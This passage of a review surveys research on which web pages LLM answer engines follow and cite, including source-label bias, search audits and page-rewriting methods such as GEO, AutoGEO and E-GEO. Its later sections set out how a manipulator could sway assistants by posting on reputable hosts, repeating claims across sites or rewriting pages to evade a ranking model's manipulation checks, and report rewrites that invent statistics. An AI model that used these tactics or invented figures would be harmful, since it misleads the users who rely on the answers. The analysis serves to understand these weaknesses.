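To test a single feature, the experimenter builds a matched pair by copying a page and changing only that feature. For the monitor, one version might have "reads within 3 mmHg" and the other "may read within about 3 mmHg". The experimenter gives both versions to the model with a question and records which one the answer follows or cites, then swaps their order and asks again, because many models favour whichever text comes first.

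When a model sees a pair of texts in both orders, it can pick version A twice, version B twice, the first text twice or the second text twice. The wording decided the result only in the first two cases. In the 27 of Laurito and colleagues' runs where Żatuchin could separate these cases, order decided 40% of the items in the median run and 84% in the worst. Swapping the texts prevents order from favouring either version, but the overall share still understates the preference. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first text 80% of the time regardless of content and chooses the model-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. Its overall share for the model-written text is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%, which looks like a mild preference.

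Any edit might change the answer a little, so a careful test also includes an edit that shouldn't matter. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a text and compared every other edit with that one.

It is hard to change a page's style without also changing its facts. Adding a price gives the reader new information, so a model that cites the page with the price may simply be giving a better answer. Even the hedge in the monitor example, "may read within about 3 mmHg", weakens the claim. Layout tests isolate style best because the words can stay the same.

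### Which pages models follow and cite

Wan and colleagues studied which pages change a model's answer to a disputed question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They collected real web paragraphs arguing for yes and for no, showed a model one of each, and told it to answer from those texts alone. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported. The LLaMA-2 version of the dataset had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

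They then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more neutral either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. Edits that tied the text more closely to the question raised it substantially. One of the most successful only added "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself at the top. The models were LLaMA-2, two other open models of that period, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, so the result describes older models. A paragraph's similarity to the question strongly predicted its win rate for every model except GPT-4.

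The largest recent matched-pair experiment is *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026), by three employees of the software company Sprinklr. They started from 100 product reviews and replaced the brand and publisher names with invented ones, so that a familiar name couldn't decide the outcome. GPT-4o then produced pairs that differed in one of 18 factors. Most factors had 80 pairs, each tested with three phrasings of the question, in both orders and with five repetitions, for a total of 2,400 trials per factor on each model. Across six models, there were 252,000 trials. The researchers presented each pair as the only two results of a web search and recorded which one the answer cited first. About 86% of the answers cited only one address, so the first citation usually reflected a choice between the two.

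The table gives the odds that a model cites the first-named version first, after adjusting for order. A value of 1 means no preference, 4.75 means the first-named version is cited first about 83 times in 100 for a typical pair, and anything above 10,000 means it is practically always cited first. The table leaves out the sixth model, which the paper calls GPT-5 in one place and GPT-5 Nano in another.

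| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic or off topic | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 |
| Listed first or second | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | 1,795 | >10,000 |
| Dated 2026 or 2019 | >10,000 | >10,000 | 68.7 | 1,494 | >10,000 |
| Price or no price | >10,000 | >10,000 | 36.1 | 6.26 | 30.4 |
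| Evidence for claims or none | 8.00 | >10,000 | 46.3 | 5.91 | 2.09 |
| Confident or hedged | 599 | 754 | 10.6 | 5.44 | 4.75 |
| Neutral or promotional | 1.45 | 362 | 2.02 | 1.81 | 2.08 |
| Organized sections or dense paragraphs | 1.68 | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1.25 |

Relevance and position had the largest effects, as they did in older work. The paper groups price and recent dates with them, reporting values above 100 in all six models, but its own figures don't support that for Kimi or for price in the GPT models. Layout had no reliable effect, and in three of the six models the point estimate slightly favours dense paragraphs. The extreme values are rough, and the fitting procedure produced warnings for several estimates, including Claude's 362 for a neutral tone.

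In the position test, the two sources differed only in their order, so citing the first had no downside. The huge values therefore show that position settles ties. When Chen and Koudas reordered eight real pages, first place helped far less. Position doesn't override large differences in content, since an on-topic page beat an off-topic one whichever came first.

GPT-5.2 practically always chose a page from 2026 over one from 2019. But its odds were only 1.99 for citing the 2026 page over an undated one, and 1.48 for citing an undated page over the 2019 one. If every page had a fixed score, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of citing the 2026 page over the 2019 one would be the product of these two, about 3, which is far below 10,000. The model seems to use dates mainly when it has two of them to compare. If so, a current date on the monitor page would help mostly against rival pages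 with an old date.

Confidence is the only aspect of tone that clearly affects most of the models, but the hedged versions were extreme. One said a robot vacuum "might possibly deliver cleaning with what could be around 30,000 Pa suction". The experiment shows that heavy hedging reduces citations, but it doesn't show that a plainly written page gains by sounding more certain. Rewriting experiments suggest that it often doesn't. In Liu and Xu's *Think Before Writing* (2026), a more authoritative tone made pages less visible on three engines, and Martinez rates the support for that technique as weak and unstable.

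### From grading to believing

Wan and colleagues found that a model's high rating of a text was poor evidence that the text would change that model's answer. They asked models to rate how convincing a paragraph was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings were barely related to the paragraph's win rate. This is fairly direct evidence against a common argument in marketing, that pages will sway models if they are written in a style the models rate highly.

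Chen, Jin and colleagues compared the two tasks for model-written text. When they asked GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 to rate the quality of passages, both scored model-written versions higher than the human originals. When they asked how suitable a passage was for answering a particular question, GPT-3.5's preference almost disappeared, while LLaMA-2's grew on one dataset and shrank on the other. They also gave the models two passages with the same correct answer and asked for an answer and the passage it came from. In this test they found no general preference for model-written text, and LLaMA-2 tended to prefer the human versions.

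The last test relies on the models' own reports of which passage they used, and Wan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt such reports. A second experiment avoids this problem by putting a true answer in one passage and a false one in the other, so that the model's answer shows which passage it followed. Both models followed the true passage in roughly 67% to 78% of cases, but GPT-3.5 did so in only about 59% of cases when the question was one it could never answer unaided. Much of the preference for true passages thus came from what the model already knew, and a false page is more likely to be followed where the model knows little.

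The argument from grading to believing holds up differently from one feature to another:

- **Hedging.** Reward models mark it down, and answer engines' models cite heavily hedged pages less. The evidence points the same way in both tasks, although a hedged page also gives the reader less to go on.
- **Layout.** Good formatting still sways strong judges, but reliable effects on citation are missing from the matched-pair experiment. Layout may still matter earlier, at retrieval.
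- **Length.** Reward models disagree about it. In a small test with 100 passages, Chen, Jin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 had no clear preference for long passages when answering questions.
- **Scholarly references.** Strong judges now mostly resist invented ones, and references didn't help real web paragraphs in Wan and colleagues' contests. Pages with actual test results or certifications did win more citations in Vishwakarma and colleagues' trials, but those add information as well as a scholarly look.

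Text that closely fit the question swayed models in both reading experiments. When Chen, Jin and colleagues had models write passages directly from a question and its answer, instead of paraphrasing a human text, GPT-3.5 preferred these passages in 75% to 86% of cases. LLaMA-2 didn't consistently prefer them. The maker can get the same advantage from a paragraph that opens with the buyer's question and answers it truthfully.

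The difference between the tasks also depends on what the user asks. The grading experiments are a poor guide to questions like "How accurate is this monitor?", which a model can answer with a fact from a page. A user who asks "Which monitor should I buy?" wants the model to choose between descriptions, much as Laurito and colleagues did when models picked GPT-4's product texts 89% of the time. Preferences that hardly affect a factual answer could therefore still decide a recommendation, particularly when the products' specifications are too similar to settle the choice.

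## Finding which sources an assistant relies on

The maker's accuracy result can appear word for word on its own page and on a respected health site. If ChatGPT cites the health site far more often, its search may be returning that site more often, or the model may favour the site once both pages are in the context. Citation counts alone can't separate these causes. Suppose ChatGPT cites the health site in 200 of 1,000 answers and the maker's page in 10. If its search returned the two pages for 800 and 40 of those answers, the model cited each page in a quarter of the answers where search returned it. The gap then comes from retrieval, so the maker wouldn't close it by making its page look more reputable to the model.

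Even this comparison is rough, because the pages also differ in rank and other content. Using a matched pair of pages that differ only in their source label avoids both problems.

### The same text under another label

The label swaps in *Source Preference in the Wild* followed this design. The twelve models acted as agents that shop, find hotels or search for papers. Both search results in a pair met the same requirements, but one came from a site the model had tended to favour and the other from one it had tended to avoid. Because labels and order were both balanced, a model that ignored labels would choose the favoured label half the time.

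The table shows, for five of the models, how many percentage points more often an item won under the favoured label than under the other. If the model always picks one of the two items, a difference of 20 points means that items won 60 of 100 choices under the favoured label and 40 under the other.

| Model | Shopping | Hotels | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
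| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |

All 36 differences across the twelve models were positive, and 33 were statistically significant. Gemini's 13.3 for hotels was one of the three exceptions. Missing information accounts for some of the shopping effect. When a listing left out a price that the user had asked about, models sometimes inferred that a familiar shop is usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings reduced the favoured shop's share by 2.8 to 28.3 points in all five models tested.

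Labels explain only part of a site's advantage. In the original searches, items from the most common favoured sites won a median of 15 points more often than an average site's items, and those from avoided sites won 18 points less often. Hiding all names and addresses moved the scores of favoured and avoided sites about 6 points towards neutral. These figures cover different sets of sites, but they suggest that labels explain about a third of the preference and the listings explain the rest. Most of the label's effect came from the web address.

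The same caution applies to the study's most striking result. Agents sometimes chose an item that met one requirement fewer than a rival. They did so 68% of the time when the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. An AI judge had scored the requirements from titles and snippets alone, so some of the "worse" items may have been better in ways it didn't count.

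Ordinary training can produce such a preference. The researchers invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models on 5,000 choices in which the better product always won. When the better product carried Kelto's name 80% of the time, the models learned that association and applied it even to equally good products, choosing Kelto in 70% to 75% of those cases. Models trained on a 50–50 split showed no preference.

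When choosing between news articles, models can give more weight to the outlet's name than to the content. Khan and colleagues gave models three articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices largely followed the names. Telling the models not to favour any source did little and sometimes increased the skew. Models also tended to treat an outlet's web address or social media handle like its name if the two looked similar. GPT-4.1 Nano, however, chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that people could exploit this tendency with lookalike names, though they didn't test any.

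### When sources disagree

A label can also affect which of two conflicting facts a model repeats. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) two tables about an invented person, building or company. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how far labels moved the model's answer:

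shift = P(answer A | tables with labels) − P(answer A | tables without labels)

The sources were also invented, so the models couldn't draw on training data about a real newspaper. Eleven of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Repetition overturned this order. When two identical tables from different social media users contradicted one government table, preference shifted toward social media by an average of 33.9 percentage points, and every model favored the social media answer. Two copies from the same user shifted it nearly as much, by 30.0 points. But when a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favored the government's answer. Repeating the text affected the models far more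 than adding another user as a source. The models had to choose a multiple-choice answer without reasoning first, so a current assistant might treat the copies more sensibly.

Asking a model which sources it relies on is a poor substitute for these experiments. Schuster and colleagues compared the models' stated preferences with their behaviour in 195 cases, and a significant preference reversed in 38 of them. Khan and colleagues found that the agreement between stated preferences and behaviour varied widely by model and by type of source.

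### What the search supplies

Audits of live products show which sources users get, but they don't separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of the model's preferences. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, put 4,706 queries to Google and five AI search systems. On average, 53% of the domains that Google's AI Overviews drew on were missing from the top 10 ordinary Google results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100.

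*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11,500 queries. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of different pages across both. On the 7,439 queries where all three returned sources, the average was between 0.11 and 0.18. With about nine pages per list, that means two or three shared pages. *Scoring With the Engine* tested only ten prompts and found almost no shared pages among ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity and Copilot.

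Low overlap also occurs between ordinary search engines. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's, using a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. Google's results agreed even less with Bing's than with those of either Google AI product. The maker therefore can't infer its visibility in one engine from its visibility in another, whether or not a language model is involved.

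Some sources go uncited because their publishers block the assistant, not because the model disfavours them. In data that Grossman and colleagues collected in December 2025, Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that appeared regularly in Google's other results, including the BBC, Reuters, *Nature* and *Consumer Reports*. All of them blocked Google-Extended, the setting that lets a site refuse Gemini the use of its pages, so Gemini could not have cited even a glowing *Consumer Reports* review at the time. AI Overviews also cited blocking sites less often than ordinary search did, although Google states that the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews.

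Retrieval can outweigh the preferences found in the label experiments, where models favour government sources and popular outlets. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary search to cite popular websites or government and educational institutions. The 1,000 most visited domains supplied the top source for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini.

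### How good the cited sources are

Audits disagree about whether AI search cites worse sources than ordinary search. For questions about US politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary search had questionable credibility, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tracked 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found that the domains cited in the overviews were more credible than those in the results beside them. The findings may differ because the audits used different questions or because the product changed between them.

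In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims from topics prone to misinformation. Among sources with a rating, the share rated credible ranged from 71.4% for GPT-5 to 86.3% for Perplexity. Most of the rest had mixed reliability, a category that includes social media. Only 2.0% of GPT-5's sources and 0.7% of Perplexity's had low credibility. When GPT-5 used its thinking mode, its credible share rose to 85.8%.

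These percentages are higher when counted by conversation, so a manipulator can reach some users with only a small share of all citations. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation source. Perplexity cited about 6 sources per conversation, and the figure was 3.5%. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

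Machine-written pages are also common among the citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the cited pages they could read, the AI-text detector Pangram labelled about 16% as AI-generated. Martinez notes that 27.1% of the cited addresses yielded no usable text. The 16% figure doesn't show that the engines favour AI-written pages, because nobody measured how common such pages were among those the engines retrieved but didn't cite. AI-written pages may be accurate, but the result shows that engines don't reliably screen them out, which matters to anyone who can produce them in bulk.

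### Independent coverage and a brand's own pages

Marketers call coverage by independent media "earned", to distinguish it from a brand's own pages and from social media. *Generative Engine Optimization: How to Dominate AI Search* (2025) reports an "overwhelming bias" towards earned media and advises brands to concentrate on getting it. Martinez points out that the study is observational, had industry support, and doesn't show that winning such coverage causes an assistant to recommend a brand.

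In *Navigating the Shift* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues put 300 questions about consumer electronics to five systems and had GPT-4o sort the sources. Where the paper leaves out a share, the table gives 100 minus the other shares.

| System | Independent media | Brand's own pages | Social media and forums | Independent pages per brand page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 41% | 26% | 34% | 1.6 |
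| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 34% | 1% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 35% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 50% | 39% | 11% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 46% | 8% | 1.0 |

The AI systems cite more independent media than Google does, but they also cite more brand pages, both at the expense of social media. Only Claude clearly over-represents independent coverage relative to brand pages. In Gemini's and Perplexity's answers, independent coverage leads brand pages by less than it does on Google.

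The user's question matters more than these averages suggest. When people compared products, independent media supplied 59% to 86% of the AI systems' sources. When they wanted to buy a particular one, brand pages supplied 52% to 68%. So the maker needs reviews for "Which monitor should I buy?" and a good page of its own for "Where can I get this one?" Independent media's lead in comparisons doesn't necessarily reflect a preference in the model, since a product has one manufacturer but may have dozens of reviewers.

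### Known and unknown brands

A brand name also works as a label. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, took a real product page for each of 24 shopping questions and replaced every name on it with a placeholder. They could then fill in the true brand, another real brand or an invented one without changing any other word. Four models without web search ranked the page against four fixed competitors.

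The page's average rank was 3.21 under its true names and 3.65 under invented ones, a loss of 0.44 places (95% interval 0.23 to 0.69). Changing the brand name caused most of the loss, and changing the product name caused about a third. Even with a little-known real brand, the page ranked 0.19 places higher than with the invented one. But a famous brand did no better than a little-known one when both appeared with the same invented product, so the difference in this test was between brands the model recognized and brands it didn't. Rewriting the page without changing its facts moved it by only 0.02 places.

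Monaco and colleagues audited GPT-5.5, Gemini and Perplexity, using 19,200 answers to questions from the Italian market. For every tenfold increase in Google searches for a brand's name, the engines mentioned the brand in about 0.9 more answers per 100. Turning on web search didn't change this relationship. Better-known brands may simply sell better products, so the relationship alone doesn't prove a bias.

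The results of the controlled test and the audit are compatible if fame helps a brand mostly before the model compares pages. When GPT-5.5 answered travel questions, its first search named 45% of the most popular brands it went on to mention, but only 7% of the least popular. In insurance the figures were 8% and 1%. Chen and Koudas had likewise found that ChatGPT searches for brands it would recommend from memory. A less famous brand can therefore lose out before the model reads any pages. Describing the buyer's budget and situation slightly weakened popular brands' advantage, perhaps because the engine then had to match products to a person instead of listing the best-known names.

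An assistant can also recognize a brand without suggesting it. Martinez reports that in a 2026 preprint by Sharma on 112 startups, ChatGPT recognized the products 99.4% of the time when a question named them, but mentioned them in response to only 3.32% of questions that asked for products of that kind. For Perplexity, the figures were 94.3% and 8.29%. These low rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. If an answer lists five products from a market of 100, an assistant choosing at random would mention each product in only 5% of answers.

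### What a manipulator can use

An outsider who can't acquire a good reputation can publish on a site that has one. Because the web address accounts for most of the source label's effect, a sponsored article or forum post may benefit from the host site's reputation, whoever wrote it. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) classifies cited publishers by how hard it is for outsiders to place text there, a measure it calls the content-injection barrier. On political questions in the United States and Japan, the mix of barriers among cited publishers differed greatly between models, while the user's politics had no consistent effect. The classes are coarse. For example, they treat all newspapers alike, although only some sell space.

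A manipulator might also repeat a claim across a dozen sites so that it seems to have a dozen independent sources. Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that the sites don't even need to look independent. However, their experiment put every copy into the context, and a live engine may discard duplicates first.

Answers are easiest to manipulate on topics with few sources, as Liu and colleagues showed with their made-up concept. Grossman and colleagues found an accidental case in which an AI Overview declared Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before it took place. The overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained the claim. Google may already limit this risk, as AI Overviews appeared for only 4.8% of queries that had begun trending within the past five days.

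Small markets may be vulnerable for a related reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank well-known products, such as family cars, and niche ones, such as family law firms in Toronto. Shuffling the retrieved snippets moved the well-known names by an average of 2.3 places and the niche names by 4.2. Swapping two names throughout the snippets moved them only slightly more, so the test is better evidence that the rankings are unstable than that they depend on the snippets' content. Still, an outsider's text can influence the order more when the model has no stable ranking to begin with.

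A preference for established sources makes this manipulation harder. A government agency or a large newspaper has procedures for checking facts and a reputation to lose, and a fraudster can't easily publish under its name. Someone who asks whether a monitor is accurate enough to guide their medication is safer with an assistant that gives a medical journal more weight than an unknown shop. But the same preference penalizes a new manufacturer whose monitor is more accurate, however good its page is. If the company started after the model's training data ends, the model can't have learned its name. TrustRank also penalized honest new sites.

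Hiding every label would remove that penalty, but it would help the fraudster's page as much as the honest newcomer's. If the labels stay, the newcomer's quickest remedy is to get its test results onto a site the model already favours. A manipulator would choose the same site, and the model can't distinguish the two by address alone.

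## Measuring what a rewritten page gains

The maker can't publish under a medical journal's name, but it can rewrite its own product page. The "up to 40%" figure in GEO marketing comes from an experiment on such rewrites. Later experiments have found effects ranging from doubling the page's share of the answer to moving the page lower in it.

### The original experiment

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice and ran the first large test of it. They collected 10,000 queries from nine sources, including real Bing and Google searches, essay questions from an Oxford college and queries written by GPT-4. About 80% of the queries are requests for information, and the rest are searches for a particular site or something to buy. For each query, they saved the text of the top five Google results.

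They ran the test on 1,000 of these queries. GPT-3.5 Turbo received each query with its five texts and wrote answers with citations. The researchers then picked one of the five texts at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it using each of nine strategies, and asked for new answers each time. One strategy adds quotations, one adds statistics, one adds references to sources, and one, keyword stuffing, adds words from the query. The other five make the text more fluent, simpler, more authoritative, more technical or richer in rare words.

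The set of queries is called GEO-Bench. A later benchmark for manipulating rankings has the same name, so a score "on GEO-Bench" may refer to a different test. All GEO-Bench results below use the original queries.

### A page's share of the answer

An answer engine's output has no ranked list in which to look up a page's position. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore measured how much of the answer cites the page, and gave earlier sentences more weight. For a source c in an answer of n sentences, the position-adjusted word count is:

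visibility(c) = Σ |s| × e^(−pos(s)/n) / Σ |s|

The numerator sums over the sentences that cite c, and the denominator sums over all the sentences. |s| is the number of words in sentence s, and pos(s) is its place in the answer. When a sentence cites several sources, each gets an equal share of its words. The researchers then rescale the results so that the scores of all sources in an answer add up to 100%.

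For example, an answer about blood-pressure monitors might have three sentences:

| Sentence | Words | Cites | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Maker's page | e^(−1/3) = 0.717 |
| 2 | 15 | Health site | e^(−2/3) = 0.513 |
| 3 | 25 | Health site and a retailer | e^(−1) = 0.368 |

The maker's page scores 20 × 0.717 = 14.3. The health site scores 15 × 0.513 + 12.5 × 0.368 = 12.3, and the retailer scores 12.5 × 0.368 = 4.6. Rescaled to total 100%, the shares are 45.9%, 39.4% and 14.7%. Dividing each score by the answer's 60 words first would not change them. The weighting puts the maker ahead of the health site, which would lead by plain word count with 45.8% to the maker's 33.3%.

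The table shows the rewritten source's average share in three tests. The second is a smaller test that Aggarwal and colleagues ran on Perplexity with 200 queries. The third is from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the nine strategies with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using the same set of queries but different competing pages.

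| Rewrite | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Perplexity | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 24.1 | 19.4 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | 29.1 | 23.1 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| More fluent | 24.7 | 26.0 | 23.7 |
| Source references added | 24.6 | 26.8 | 21.5 |
| More authoritative | 21.3 | 25.9 | 22.1 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7 | 21.9 | 18.1 |

The claimed gain of "up to 40%" comes from the second row. The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is 7.9 percentage points, or 41% in relative terms. In a 200-word answer, that is roughly 16 more words that cite the page. All five texts were already in the context, so the gain doesn't measure whether rewriting helps a page get retrieved.

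The ranking of the strategies also depends on the model. With Gemini, quotations raised the share by 19% instead of 41%, and statistics raised it by only 2%. Better fluency kept more of its effect than any other strategy, and keyword stuffing lowered the share in all three tests.

The test on Perplexity, a commercial product, didn't use its search. Perplexity doesn't let users choose which web pages it reads, so the researchers uploaded the texts as files and made sure that the answers drew only on them. They also report a 37% gain on Perplexity from adding statistics. That gain is on a second measure, in which GPT-3.5 rates how prominent and influential each source seems. Adding source references lowered the score on this measure from 24.7 to 19.0, although it raised the page's share of the text.

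The added statistics may also be false. In one published example, for the question of whether robots should replace human workers, the rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade", and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Martinez notes that the experiment did not strictly require added statistics or references to be true. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the statistics strategy to 80 product descriptions, and an automatic check against the products' specifications flagged all 80 for unsupported or contradictory numbers. A model that must add statistics but has no new data will make them up. The gain from "adding statistics" may therefore come largely from distorting the page's information, and a maker who adds only real figures can't count on getting it.

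### Learning what an engine rewards

The nine strategies were guesses about what a model might like. Wu and colleagues built AutoGEO to infer the preferences from an engine's own behaviour, in five steps:

1. The engine answers a query from five documents, and AutoGEO selects the two documents whose visibility in the answer differs most.
2. A language model reads the query and both documents, learns which one did better, and writes an explanation.
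3. A second prompt turns the explanation into general rules for a good source.
4. With tens of thousands of such rules, AutoGEO splits them into chunks, merges similar rules within each chunk, and repeats this until one list remains.
5. A final prompt removes vague and spurious rules.

For research questions, the resulting rules for Gemini include "State the key conclusion at the beginning of the document." For shopping questions, they call for model numbers, technical specifications and pros and cons. Only 35% of the keywords appeared in both sets of rules.

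The explanations in step 2 are a weak point because models' reports of what influences them are unreliable, as Wan and colleagues found when they compared ratings with behaviour. The explaining model also received a list of factors to consider, such as structure and completeness. The same Gemini models did the explaining and merging for all three engines, which may partly explain why the engines' rules overlap so much. But the rules have some validity, because each one raised visibility when Wu and colleagues tested them one at a time on Gemini.

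AutoGEO applies the rules in two ways. The simpler version puts them in a prompt and asks a powerful model to rewrite the page. The cheaper version trains a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which costs less than 1% as much to run. The small model first learns to imitate the powerful model's rewrites. It then writes several versions of each page, and each version earns a reward:

reward = visibility in the engine's answer + share of rules followed + agreement with the original's key points

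AutoGEO standardizes each of the three parts of the reward within the group of versions, so that none dominates just because its numbers are larger. Training then makes versions with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. The third part discourages gaining visibility by changing the page's meaning.

On research questions with Gemini as the engine, the average share rose from 20.2% to 43.8% with the prompted version and to 38.5% with the small model. The best of the nine older strategies reached 27.8%. With Claude 3 Haiku as the engine, the prompted version reached only 30.5%. Removing the reward for following rules hurt the small model more than removing the reward for visibility, perhaps because visibility in a single answer is a noisy signal.

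FeatGEO, by Liu and Xu, has a language model write a new page instead of editing an existing one. The model writes the page to match a setting, which is a set of 13 numbers for features such as the density of statistics, the depth of headings and the strength of the authoritative tone. FeatGEO searches for good settings, starting from those of pages that the engine often cites on the topic. It generates a page for each candidate setting, inserts it among five competing pages, and scores its visibility and the quality of its content. It keeps the settings that no other setting beats on both scores, varies them at random and repeats. The main experiments used 8 candidates over 8 rounds and scored each one five times, for about 320 trials.

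The visibility of an advertising page rose from 13.3% to 18.3% with GPT-4o-mini as the engine, and from 8.9% to 15.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pages advertised made-up products, and the prompt that produced them required impressive statistics and authentic-sounding testimonials, much of which an honest maker would have to leave out. The search also showed a conflict between visibility and quality. For one education query, the most visible page got a 23.7% share with a quality score of 87.8, while the best-written page got 8.4% with a score of 92.7.

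The settings also don't give a simple rule for rewriting a page. Liu and Xu held one feature at a time at its minimum and optimized the others. Visibility fell most when that feature was statistics or source references. Yet in the education example, the more visible page had fewer of both than the better-written one.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticGEO*, observed that for nearly half of the pages they examined, none of the nine original strategies worked. Their system keeps an archive of varied rewriting strategies and mutates them to create new ones. A small model called the critic predicts how much each strategy would help a particular page, so the system needs fewer queries to the real engine. With the critic, the system kept 98% of its performance while using 41% of the engine feedback.

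### Where the gains shrink

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of the original strategies, a combination of all seven, and a new one that puts a short structured summary at the top of the page. It used about 1,900 queries in six domains: shop products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. It measured how many places a page moved up in the answer's citation order after the rewrite.

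With GPT-4o-mini as the engine, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain showed a statistically significant gain. (The results table lists ten methods, which makes 60 combinations, but it shows the same three gains.) The summary moved shop products up by 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and the combined rewrite moved shop products up by 0.18. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain. Moving an unedited page to the front of the context raised it far more, by 2.77 places for shop products and 0.87 for web questions.

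The 51 failures out of 54 are strong evidence against a large general benefit, but some of those 51 may have had some effect. The statistical test included a strict correction for testing many methods. Better fluency moved debate pages up by 0.32 places, more than twice its standard error, but didn't pass. The test was also designed to detect only improvements, so it couldn't flag harm. Adding statistics moved debate pages down by 0.80 places and web pages down by 0.53.

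Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, studied shopping in more depth. They turned posts from a Reddit forum about durable goods into 13,746 detailed requests and matched each with ten Amazon listings. A language model rewrote one listing without seeing the request, and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the ten listings before and after the rewrite. Of fifteen hand-written rewriting instructions, eleven moved the listing down on average. The other four moved it up by 0.02 to 0.14 places, and the smallest of these gains are indistinguishable from zero.

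Bagga and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 read the results and revise each instruction to improve it. Scores rose in 63 of 75 combinations of instruction and ranking model. The fifteen revised instructions also became more alike. They asked for text that matches likely requests, contains relevant keywords, is easy to scan and keeps the facts.

Most of those 63 improvements only made up for a bad starting point, so they are weak evidence of the gain over leaving the listing alone. The table shows that gain, averaged over the five ranking models.

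| Model that rewrote the listing | Instruction | Average change in places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Write like an advertisement | −1.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | Sound authoritative | −0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | The same, after optimization | +0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | Use rare vocabulary, after optimization (the best of the fifteen) | +0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One plain sentence asking for a higher rank | −0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | The same sentence | −0.03 |
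| GPT-5 | The same sentence | +0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same sentence | +0.57 |

The choice of rewriting model mattered more than the optimization. GPT-5's rewrites from a one-sentence instruction gained about twice as much as GPT-4.1's rewrites from the best optimized instruction. This weakens the negative result of Puerto and colleagues, because they did all their rewriting with GPT-4o-mini. In E-GEO, GPT-4o-mini's rewrites from the same one-sentence instruction lost rank with all five ranking models.

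An optimizer might also raise a listing's rank by deceiving the model that ranks it. Bagga and colleagues told the ranking models to mark down manipulative listings and report them. They then optimized four instructions, three of them manipulative, to rank high and avoid being reported. The manipulative instructions became more like neutral, factual-sounding prose. Bagga and colleagues conclude that the gains came from better content. The fall in reports is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because avoiding reports was part of the goal and a ranking model can't determine from a calm description whether its numbers are true.

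### When competitors rewrite too

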